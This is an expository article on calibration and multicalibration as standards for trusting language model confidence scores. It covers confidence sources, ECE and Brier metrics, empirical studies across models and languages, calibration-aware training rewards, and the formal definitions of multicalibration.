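# Multicalibration as a standard for trusting language model confidence

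## What it means for a model's confidence to be right

A language model's wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. One remedy is to give each answer a score, the probability that it is correct. The score is useful only if it relates to how often the model is right. The usual test is calibration, which requires that about 80% of the answers scored 0.80 be correct, for example. Multicalibration is a stricter test that applies the same condition within each of many overlapping groups of questions.

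Both tests apply to claims, which are statements or answers from a model that someone can mark as correct (1) or incorrect (0). For example, "Springfield is the capital of Illinois" is a claim. A page of career advice may contain several claims but is not one itself. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 assigned to a claim as the probability that it is correct.

The right confidence score for a single claim is hard to define. Springfield either is the capital of Illinois or it isn't, so the "probability" that this answer is correct is arguably just 1 or 0. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out this difficulty in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, and add that in practice nobody could learn the right value separately for every possible question-answer pair. They settle for a property of many claims taken together. Calibration is the simplest such property.

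### Where the number comes from

The most direct source of a model's confidence is its own text. A user asks for an answer and a confidence level, and the model writes a stated confidence, such as "61%" or "medium". In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. When the model used words, they converted each of the five possible words to a number by taking the midpoint of the interval it stood for, which was 0.2 wide. Other methods infer confidence from hedging phrases, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) groups with written numbers.

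A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. This product is tiny for long answers, however good they are, so Detommaso and colleagues use a geometric mean instead. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. Both figures measure uncertainty about wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all make the same claim, but they split the probability among them. As Lin and colleagues note, every paraphrase of a claim may therefore have a low probability even when the claim itself is not in doubt. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single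 letter.

A third approach asks the model to judge a proposed answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, offered "True" and "False" as options, and measured the probability of "True", which they called P(True). Implementations usually divide this by the total probability of both options, so a model with 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False" gets a score of 0.75. Spelling also affects the score, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several variants of each word, with and without capitals or a leading space. This method avoids the paraphrase problem because it uses the probability of a verdict on the answer rather than the probability of the answer's wording.

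Agreement among repeated samples is the remaining common source of confidence scores. Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can yield different answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample many responses, use a second model to reduce each one to a short answer, and take the share of the most common answer as the score. If seven samples in ten reduce to "Paris", the score is 0.70. But agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is true. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists other causes of agreement, including a shared misconception and a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. With four options, the score also can't fall below 0.25, even if the model guesses at random, because the most common answer always takes at least a quarter of the samples.

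A person's access to the model determines which of these measures they can compute. Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's text, although agreement multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Token probabilities and P(True) need numbers from inside the model, and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) notes that such methods are harder to apply when a company offers its model only through an interface that hides those numbers.

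### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if P(correct | score = v) = v for every value v that it takes. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a small example in which a model assigns a score of 0.7 to ten answers. The model is calibrated at 0.7 if seven of them are correct, but not if four are.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so analysts sort them into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and compare the average score in each bin with the accuracy there. A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the fraction correct on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, such as when claims scored around 90% are correct only 60% of the time, and points above it show underconfidence. Many diagrams include a histogram along the bottom that shows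 how many claims fall in each bin. The histogram is worth checking first, because a point far from the diagonal may be based on only three claims.

The diagram also depends on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different diagrams. Their method chooses the bins automatically and adds bands around the diagonal to show how far the curve would deviate by chance if the forecasts were calibrated.

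Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the share of claims in each bin. Pavlovic works through nine answers from an image classifier that has to name an animal, with five equal bins, two of them empty:

| Score range | Answers | Correct | Average score | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
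| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. Using ten bins instead of five raises it to about 0.18 for the same answers. One answer has a score of exactly 0.70, on the boundary between two of the ten bins, and putting it in the upper bin raises the ECE to about 0.24. Nine answers are far too few for a serious measurement, but ECE is also sensitive to binning on larger data sets, though less so.

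### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score, the main alternative to ECE, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for weather forecasts. A claim given 0.8 confidence receives a penalty of 0.04 if it is correct and 0.64 if it is incorrect. Giving every claim 0.5 confidence results in a Brier score of 0.25. The expected penalty is smallest when the confidence equals the true probability, so a forecaster cannot gain by reporting a higher or lower number.

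The Brier score mixes two things, and some short algebra separates them. Take all the claims with the same score v, and let q be the fraction that are correct. Their average penalty is

q(1 − v)² + (1 − q)v² = v² − 2vq + q.

Adding and subtracting q² turns the right-hand side into

(v − q)² + q(1 − q).

Averaging over all the score values in use, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) does in its derivation, gives

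Brier score = average of (v − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

The (v − q)² term is the squared calibration error. The q(1 − q) term is the remaining variance among claims with the same score. It is zero if those claims are all correct or all incorrect, and it peaks at 0.25 when half of them are correct. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits this split to Sanders in 1963. The split holds only approximately when continuous scores are binned.

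A perfectly calibrated model can still have a poor Brier score if its scores do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Detommaso and colleagues also warn that the model with the lower Brier score may be the worse calibrated of two. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert observe that statistical correction can always fix reliability, their word for calibration. But mapping old scores to new ones does not make a forecast better at separating cases. That takes further information, such as the subject of the question.

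### Two hundred questions, all scored 0.70

Detommaso and colleagues show what calibration leaves out by comparing questions about US state capitals with questions asking for academic citations for theorems in functional analysis. A model will probably do much better on the capitals. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 capital questions correctly and 50 of 100 citation questions, and every answer gets a confidence score of 0.70.

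The model is correct on 140 of 200 questions, or 70%, which matches the confidence it gives each answer. The reliability diagram therefore has a single point, on the diagonal, and the ECE is zero. But the model's confidence is 20 points too low for questions about capitals and 20 points too high for citations. Plotting the two kinds of question separately would put one point well above the diagonal and the other well below it. A researcher who asks only for citations sees 70% confidence on answers that are correct half the time, and couldn't detect the problem from the overall figures.

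The Brier score reflects the loss but doesn't show where it comes from. With 0.70 on everything, the score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, all of it variance that the confidence scores leave unexplained. Scores of 0.90 on capitals and 0.50 on citations would also be perfectly calibrated, and would lower the Brier score to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error in each group. But someone who sees only the 0.21 can't tell whether the questions were hard to tell apart or the method that assigned the confidence scores ignored an obvious distinction.

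Splitting by subject helps, but the same averaging still happens within each subject. Lin and colleagues ran into this when they made training data for GPT-3 by labelling each answer with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. They acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplication. That confidence would be right for two-digit multiplication as a whole but too low for such an easy problem.

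### What a certificate would have to specify

An auditor, a person or body that checks a predictor, may want to certify that a model's confidence deserves trust. The claim "the model is calibrated" is too vague to certify.

A calibration certificate would have to specify which confidence score it covers, because one model has several. Ding compared three of them for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.30 for agreement among samples, 0.39 for P(True), and 0.32 for stated confidence, though only 39 of the 50 questions yielded a usable number for stated confidence. The certificate should also include the wording of the prompt, which can change the ECE. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, the small model Phi-2 had an ECE of 0.064 under one True/False prompt and 0.080 under another on the same science questions.

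A statement that a model is calibrated would also have to specify which claims it covers. Calibration depends on both the score and the distribution of questions, so a new mix of questions can make a calibrated model miscalibrated without any change to the model. If users ask for three citations for every state capital, the model in the example is correct 60% of the time, and its confidence of 0.70 is too high on average. Detommaso and colleagues limit their guarantee to prompts distributed like their calibration data and exclude adversarial prompts.

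The score also has to hold within groups. The examples of capitals and citations show why an overall figure is not enough, but not how narrow the groups should be.

A standard needs to define how error is measured and how much is acceptable. A 20-point miss is 0.20 as an absolute error but 0.04 as a squared error, and an average over groups can hide a large error in one of them. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that raw ECE and Brier scores tend to be better for the more accurate model, even when two models assign confidence in the same way. For example, a model that gives every answer 0.90 confidence has an ECE of 0.30 if it is correct 60% of the time and 0.10 if it is correct 80% of the time. A model could therefore meet an ECE threshold because it answers more questions correctly, even if it has no skill at judging its own answers.

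The certificate should identify who decided which claims count as correct and how they decided. Detommaso and colleagues take the labels as given and decline to say what makes an answer good. For one set of trivia questions, they based the labels on word overlap between the model's answer and an answer key, so a score fitted to those labels, strictly speaking, predicts word overlap. Human labels are also imperfect because annotators can disagree for good reasons, as Pavlovic points out, and a majority vote erases that disagreement before anyone measures calibration.

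Finally, a certificate needs to state which model version it covers and how long it is valid. Ding's main data came from 53 participants in a university course who ran the models themselves. Nobody recorded which dated versions they used, and that information can't be recovered now. Ding reran part of the comparison on versions from April 2025 and found a similar pattern, but on only 48 questions. An auditor missing the same records could not say which model version a certificate covered.

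## How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy

Some language models are well calibrated on average even though nobody trained them to be. The clearest evidence comes from base models, which have been trained to predict the next token of existing text but not to act as assistants. Nakkiran and colleagues used agreement among samples as the confidence score and ran more than 650 tests on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

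For each question, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and sampled 50 responses. They compared final answers directly on mathematics questions. On trivia and other factual questions, a second language model judged which answers meant the same thing, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as the same answer.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a single sentence. This held for school arithmetic, competition mathematics, trivia, and a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the large ones, whereas Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

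### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result through the quantity that training minimises. This is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. Take all the questions on which the model's leading answer has probability c, and let a be the fraction on which that answer is correct. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by a factor eᵗ, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The average loss changes by

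log(1 − c + c·eᵗ) − a·t.

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − a. If c and a differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. For example, if the model is 70% confident but correct only 60% of the time, the best adjustment is t ≈ −0.44, which lowers the leading answer's probability to 0.60 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. When c equals a, no adjustment of this kind helps. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such reweighting of its leading answers would reduce its loss.

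The theorem doesn't establish that any real model has reached that point. For that, the paper assumes that ordinary training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, and it proves only weaker versions of this assumption. The assumption is fairly modest, because a model can pick up the easy gains and still be far from the best possible predictor.

The improvement is easy to learn only when the model can estimate its answer in advance. A model writes one token at a time, so to shift probability away from "Paris" it must estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". It can plausibly do this for a question about a capital city, but much less plausibly for a long calculation, where it has no good estimate of its final answer until it has done the working. On this account, calibration should fail when a model reasons step by step before answering (chain-of-thought).

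They tested this link on school arithmetic with five Qwen2.5 base models and three styles of response. For each of the 15 combinations, they trained a small add-on to predict the spread of the model's own answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on predicted well. Predictions were poor and calibration error was high for all the chain-of-thought combinations and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it is limited to 15 data points from one model family on one data set.

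The argument also requires the questions to resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common human misconceptions. A model asked such a question 50 times can give the same popular wrong answer each time.

They also sketch an extension to several kinds of question at once. A base model should be calibrated on both trivia and arithmetic if it can easily tell them apart, because it could then learn a separate adjustment for each. So there is some reason to expect calibration within groups a model can easily recognise, and much less reason to expect it within groups it can't.

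### What instruction tuning and reasoning change

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. This training often includes reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Rewarding good answers does not necessarily reward accurate probabilities, so the argument from log loss no longer applies.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second was the base model after further training on example responses, still with log loss. The third was the second version after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the responses that people or other models preferred. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three share a starting point, this comparison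 is better evidence about the effect of the training method than a comparison between model families would be.

The calibration errors for Qwen3 models on competition mathematics show how large the change can be. They are computed with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE), which averages over nearby scores instead of using bins. The short-answer columns have two figures, one for answers written as a phrase and one for answers written as a sentence.

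| Model | Base, short answers | Base, chain-of-thought | Tuned, short answers | Tuned, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018, 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941, 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017, 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947, 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030, 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951, 0.504 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is close to the worst possible and means that the samples were almost unanimous and almost always wrong. But the responses behind that figure may not be typical, because Qwen models sometimes worked through a problem even when the prompt asked for a bare answer, and the researchers discarded responses in the single-phrase style that ran too long. People would also normally let a tuned model reason about competition mathematics, so the last column is closer to ordinary use.

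The direction of the error varies too. Base models with chain-of-thought were underconfident. On school arithmetic, for example, 30 of 50 responses might reach the same answer while the other 20 give various different ones. The most common answer is then almost always right, but its confidence score is only 0.60. Tuned models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on school arithmetic and overconfident on competition mathematics, so a single correction for "mathematics" would make calibration worse on one of them.

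None of these tests covers the strongest commercial models of 2026. Those models are instruction-tuned and usually reason before they answer, and the argument for calibration doesn't hold under either condition. They may still be well calibrated, but results for base models are not evidence that they are.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can also train for calibration directly. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model write a stated confidence q after its answer, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward:

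reward = correct − (q − correct)².

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.96, and a wrong answer with the same confidence scores −0.64. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores −0.01.

It isn't obvious that this is safe. The model might learn to give answers that are certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, and so avoid the penalty altogether. The algebra from the Brier score rules this out. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and subtracting that from p leaves

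expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q = p, so honest confidence is best for any given answer. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct.

Some scoring rules don't work here. With a log penalty in place of the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct earns about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model states its confidence as 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns more, at 0. Damani and colleagues point out that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration had a similar flaw.

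The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, which gave the model reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar sets of questions. In one comparison, they used the ordinary reward and trained a second model to predict whether each answer was correct.

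| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's ECE of 0.53 is worse than the results for base models above, mostly because confidence was measured differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among samples, whereas the 0.53 is based on the confidence the model writes when asked. Next-token training gives no particular reason to expect that written number to be right.

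After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence was also no better than random at telling right answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.50. The new reward raised it to 0.69.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 in a mathematics experiment, with almost no loss of accuracy. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

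On unfamiliar questions, an ECE of 0.21 means that the model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by about 20 points on average, seven times the error on the familiar task. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this error and add that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other. Someone who tested the model only on HotpotQA would greatly overestimate how well calibrated it is.

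### Errors that cancel out

The choice of questions matters at least as much for other scores. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of scoring confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o. Averaged over the models, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.15 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.61 on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. When the score was the probability of the answer's wording, the ECE rose from 0.08 on SciQ to 0.39 on PopQA.

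At least those differences follow the names of the data sets, so anyone can look for them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for errors inside a data set without choosing any groups beforehand. They define a miscalibration field, which is the gap at each input x between the true probability of a correct answer and the score f(x):

δ(x) = P(correct | x) − f(x).

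A negative value means overconfidence. In the earlier example, where every answer was scored 0.70, the field is +0.20 on state capitals and −0.20 on citations, and its average is zero.

Nobody can observe δ(x) for a single question. A claim scored 0.70 turns out either correct, which leaves a residual of +0.30, or incorrect, which leaves −0.70. Averaging the residuals of similar questions would remove most of the noise, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar let a small neural network learn this:

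1. They run the language model on each question and record the score, whether the answer is correct, and the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model's last layer computes after reading the prompt.
2. They subtract the score from the outcome to get the residual.
3. The small network turns each hidden state into a point in a new space with 128 dimensions.
4. The estimate of δ at a question is a weighted average of the residuals of training questions. The weight is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between two points and σ sets how far the average reaches.
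5. Training adjusts the small network to make the squares of these averages large. If overconfident and underconfident questions sit side by side, their residuals cancel and the average is near zero, so the network does better by moving them apart.
6. A penalty applies to points with too few neighbours. Without it, the network could isolate every question, and each "average" would be one noisy residual.

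They choose the σ and penalty strength that give the best Brier score on separate data after the estimate is added to the original score. In an artificial test with three clusters of points, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated, the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. The estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one.

They then applied the method to 12 base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice: MMLU covers many academic subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and MedMCQA is medical. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the model has to predict which one a person preferred. In each case they picked out the test questions with an estimated error of more than 0.05 and divided them into two regions, one for each direction of error. They compared the smoothed ECE of the worse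 calibrated region with that of the whole test set. The table gives the difference for five of the models.

| Model | HH-RLHF | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.118 | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

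No model does badly on every benchmark, and the benchmark with the largest hidden error differs from one model to the next. A model can have a difference near zero and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it is equally overconfident about everything.

The difference was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark. The share of questions affected is less clear, because Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that the worse region held 41% of the test questions on average in those 18 cases, but the sizes they list for the same cases average about 26%. The sizes also vary a lot, with the region holding 41% of the questions for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU but only 0.7%, or roughly eight questions, for Gemma-3-1B on MMLU-Pro.

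Any method that searches for badly calibrated regions will find some by chance. To see how much of the effect was chance, the researchers shuffled the correctness labels in the training data for six of the combinations and repeated the whole search 20 times for each. The difference fell from 0.117 to zero for Ministral-3-14B on HH-RLHF, and from 0.124 to 0.025 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the most striking case in the table, it fell only from 0.135 to 0.063. The hidden error there is real, but nearly half of its apparent size could come from the search itself.

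When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar coloured the MMLU-Pro questions by subject for Qwen3-8B, the overconfident and underconfident regions each contained a mixture of subjects. An auditor who checked calibration one subject at a time might miss these regions.

The estimated field can also correct the scores. If the estimated error δ at a question indicates overconfidence, the correction lowers the score by a proportion tanh(α|δ|). If it indicates underconfidence, the correction raises the score by the same proportion of its distance from 1. The constant α comes from separate data. With α = 1, a score of 0.70 and an estimated error of −0.20 give a new score of about 0.56.

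They compared this with two standard corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which apply the same correction to all questions with the same score. Both improved calibration on the whole test set but often made it worse on questions where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without making calibration worse elsewhere. In the worst region, it outperformed isotonic regression most where the field varied most. The comparison favours the local method somewhat, because the same estimated field defines the regions and drives the correction. Still, a rule based only on the score can't raise one 0.70 and lower another, however much data it has.

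### Other languages

Calibration differs widely by language, a grouping anyone can check. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight model families on translated versions of MMLU in 15 languages, using the probability of the chosen option as the score. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 in the other languages, while DeepSeek had 0.091 and 0.262. Calibration was worse outside English for every family except Olmo3, which did badly in both (0.287 in English and 0.272 elsewhere).

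More multilingual training data seems to help calibration outside English. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had an ECE 0.055 higher outside English than in English. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the difference was only 0.016. The models differ in other ways, including the total amount of training text, so this is weak evidence at best. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, LLaMA3's Brier score also tended to be better in languages with more text on the web.

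Some of LLaMA3's figures for individual languages seem inconsistent. For Chinese, Zhou and colleagues report an ECE of 0.419 and a Brier score of 0.196. That calibration error accounts for at least 0.419² ≈ 0.176 of the Brier score, which leaves only 0.02 for the rest. A remainder that small would require confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but the AUROC is 0.51. With an accuracy of 23%, the Brier score should be around 0.35. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the ECE and Brier score were computed from different confidence scores. The gap between English and other languages appears in seven of the eight families, so it doesn't depend on this case, but the fivefold ratio for LLaMA3 might.

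The gap between English and other languages also appears outside multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues had LLaMA3 answer open-ended factual questions and solve arithmetic problems with chain-of-thought, and measured its confidence in four ways, including P(True) and stated confidence. The average ECE on the factual questions was 0.176 in English and 0.354 in other languages. On arithmetic, it was 0.147 in English and 0.301 in other languages.

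Temperature scaling fitted to all languages together slightly worsened LLaMA3's calibration, raising its average ECE on the translated MMLU questions from 0.224 to 0.234. Zhou and colleagues reduced it to 0.060 by reading the probabilities from earlier layers of the network, chosen separately for each language. They suspect that training centred on English makes the final layer less well calibrated for other languages.

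Uneven confidence affects services that answer with a small, cheap model and pass a question to a larger one when the small model's confidence is low. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu with three pairs of models. They measured how well low confidence identified the mistakes that the larger model would fix, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for questions that required knowledge and reasoning, because the small models were often confident and wrong.

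The share of questions passed to the larger model also differed between languages, by up to 30 percentage points when all four shared a single quota. Giving each language its own equal quota removed the difference and reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Other wordings and other answers

A confidence score might also depend on the wording of the request. Xia and colleagues tested this with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", while keeping the question itself the same. When the answer kept the same meaning, the score changed very little. On SciQ, the average standard deviation across wordings was about 0.01 for stated confidence, 0.05 for P(True), and 0.11 for the least steady of the ten scoring methods. The test doesn't cover rewordings of the question, which are probably more common in real use, or deliberate attempts to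 manipulate confidence.

Scores were about as steady when the model gave the same answer in different words, but they changed too little when the answer's meaning changed. A useful score should usually change then, because two conflicting answers can't normally both be correct. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much further apart the scores were for answers with different meanings than for answers with the same meaning. A perfect confidence score would get 1. Stated confidence got 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, and P(True), one of the better methods, got 0.18 and 0.25.

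A simulation in the same paper shows how such a score can still pass a calibration test. Each simulated question has ten answers, and the probability that an answer is correct depends on the question's difficulty. One of the simulated scores is this probability, so all answers to the same question get the same score, whether they are right or wrong. The score still has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, better than most real methods.

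One of the ten real methods works in much the same way. It trains a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so its score doesn't depend on the answer. Its ECE was 0.06 on SciQ and 0.08 on PopQA, among the better results, and it ranked best of the ten methods on average across the measures. Such a score could help someone decide whether to ask the model a question, but it wouldn't help them choose between two answers the model had already given.

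## What multicalibration requires

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in a large collection fixed in advance. This rules out errors that cancel in an overall calibration test. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, a paper on fairness, to prevent a kind of discrimination that can arise even when the data are accurate.

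One of their examples is a lender that predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. Suppose one community is poorer on average and its members are less likely to repay. An algorithm that maximises the lender's returns may learn to separate good risks from bad ones elsewhere but give everyone in this community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community. They are still far too low for the members who could easily repay, even if the lender's records would easily identify them. Checking calibration by race or sex would not reveal the problem, because the people it harms are a subgroup of the community.

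### Groups and the error formula

A group is a set of claims that a yes-or-no rule picks out. Detommaso and colleagues write the rule as a function g, with g(x) = 1 if the claim x belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't. A claim x includes both the question and the answer, so a group can be "answers longer than 100 words" or "questions about chemistry". The group class G is the collection of these rules. Groups may overlap, since a question can be both about mathematics and at high-school level.

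The multicalibration error of a confidence score f is

max over g in G of Σᵥ | E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y) ] |.

The outcome y is 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. The sum runs over the values v that the score takes. There must be finitely many, so in practice people round scores to a grid such as 0.05, 0.10, 0.15. The factor 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 when the claim has score v and 0 otherwise. E is the average over all claims, including those outside the group, which contribute zero. The absolute value stops an error at one score from cancelling an error at another, and the maximum gives the error for the worst group.

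In the earlier example, all 200 questions were scored 0.70, with 90% accuracy on state capitals and 50% on academic citations. For the capitals, the average of v − y is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20. They make up half of the claims, so their term is half of 0.20, or 0.10, after dropping the sign. The citations also give 0.10, and the group of all 200 questions gives zero. With these three groups, the multicalibration error is 0.10.

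Papers define test functions differently, so a tolerance of 0.10 may be stricter in one paper than in another. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) uses test functions that equal +1 inside a group and −1 outside it. On the same 200 questions, the test function that is +1 on capitals and −1 on citations gives an error of 0.20.

Calibration on two groups does not guarantee calibration where they overlap. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of questions of each of the following four kinds, always with a score of 0.70, and gets these shares right:

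| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 50% |
| History | 50% | 90% |

Accuracy is 70% in mathematics, history, English and Spanish, so the error is zero if the class contains only those four groups. Adding "mathematics in Spanish" to the class raises the error to 0.05, a quarter of the 20-point gap. An auditor who wants protection for combinations of attributes has to include those combinations in the class.

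### From calibration to swap multicalibration

Multicalibration is one of several related conditions. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) starts from accuracy in expectation, which requires only that the average score equal the overall accuracy. Calibration strengthens this by requiring the equality among claims with the same score, and multiaccuracy by requiring it within each group. If the class of groups includes the group of all claims, multicalibration implies both calibration and multiaccuracy.

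Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other. In the example of capitals and citations, the scores are calibrated overall but not multiaccurate. For the reverse case, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a population in which every outcome has a probability of one half, and a predictor that assigns 1 to half of the people and 0 to the rest. If a model scored claims this way, choosing at random which ones get a 1, its average score and its accuracy would both be 0.5 in every group. But half of the claims with a score of 1 would be wrong, and an individual score would carry no information about whether the claim is correct. The scores would be multiaccurate without being calibrated.

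A score can also satisfy calibration and multiaccuracy together, which Casacuberta and colleagues call calibrated multiaccuracy, and still fail multicalibration. In this example there are 50 claims for each combination of score and subject:

| Score | Accuracy in history | Accuracy in chemistry | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Average: 0.70 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

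The last column matches the scores, so the model is calibrated overall. The bottom row shows that it is multiaccurate. But a chemist learns nothing from the difference between scores of 0.60 and 0.80, and a historian should treat the difference as twice as large as it looks. Each subject has a multicalibration error of 0.05.

Swap multicalibration is stronger again. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, define it by exchanging the sum and the maximum:

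Σᵥ max over g in G of | E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y) ] |.

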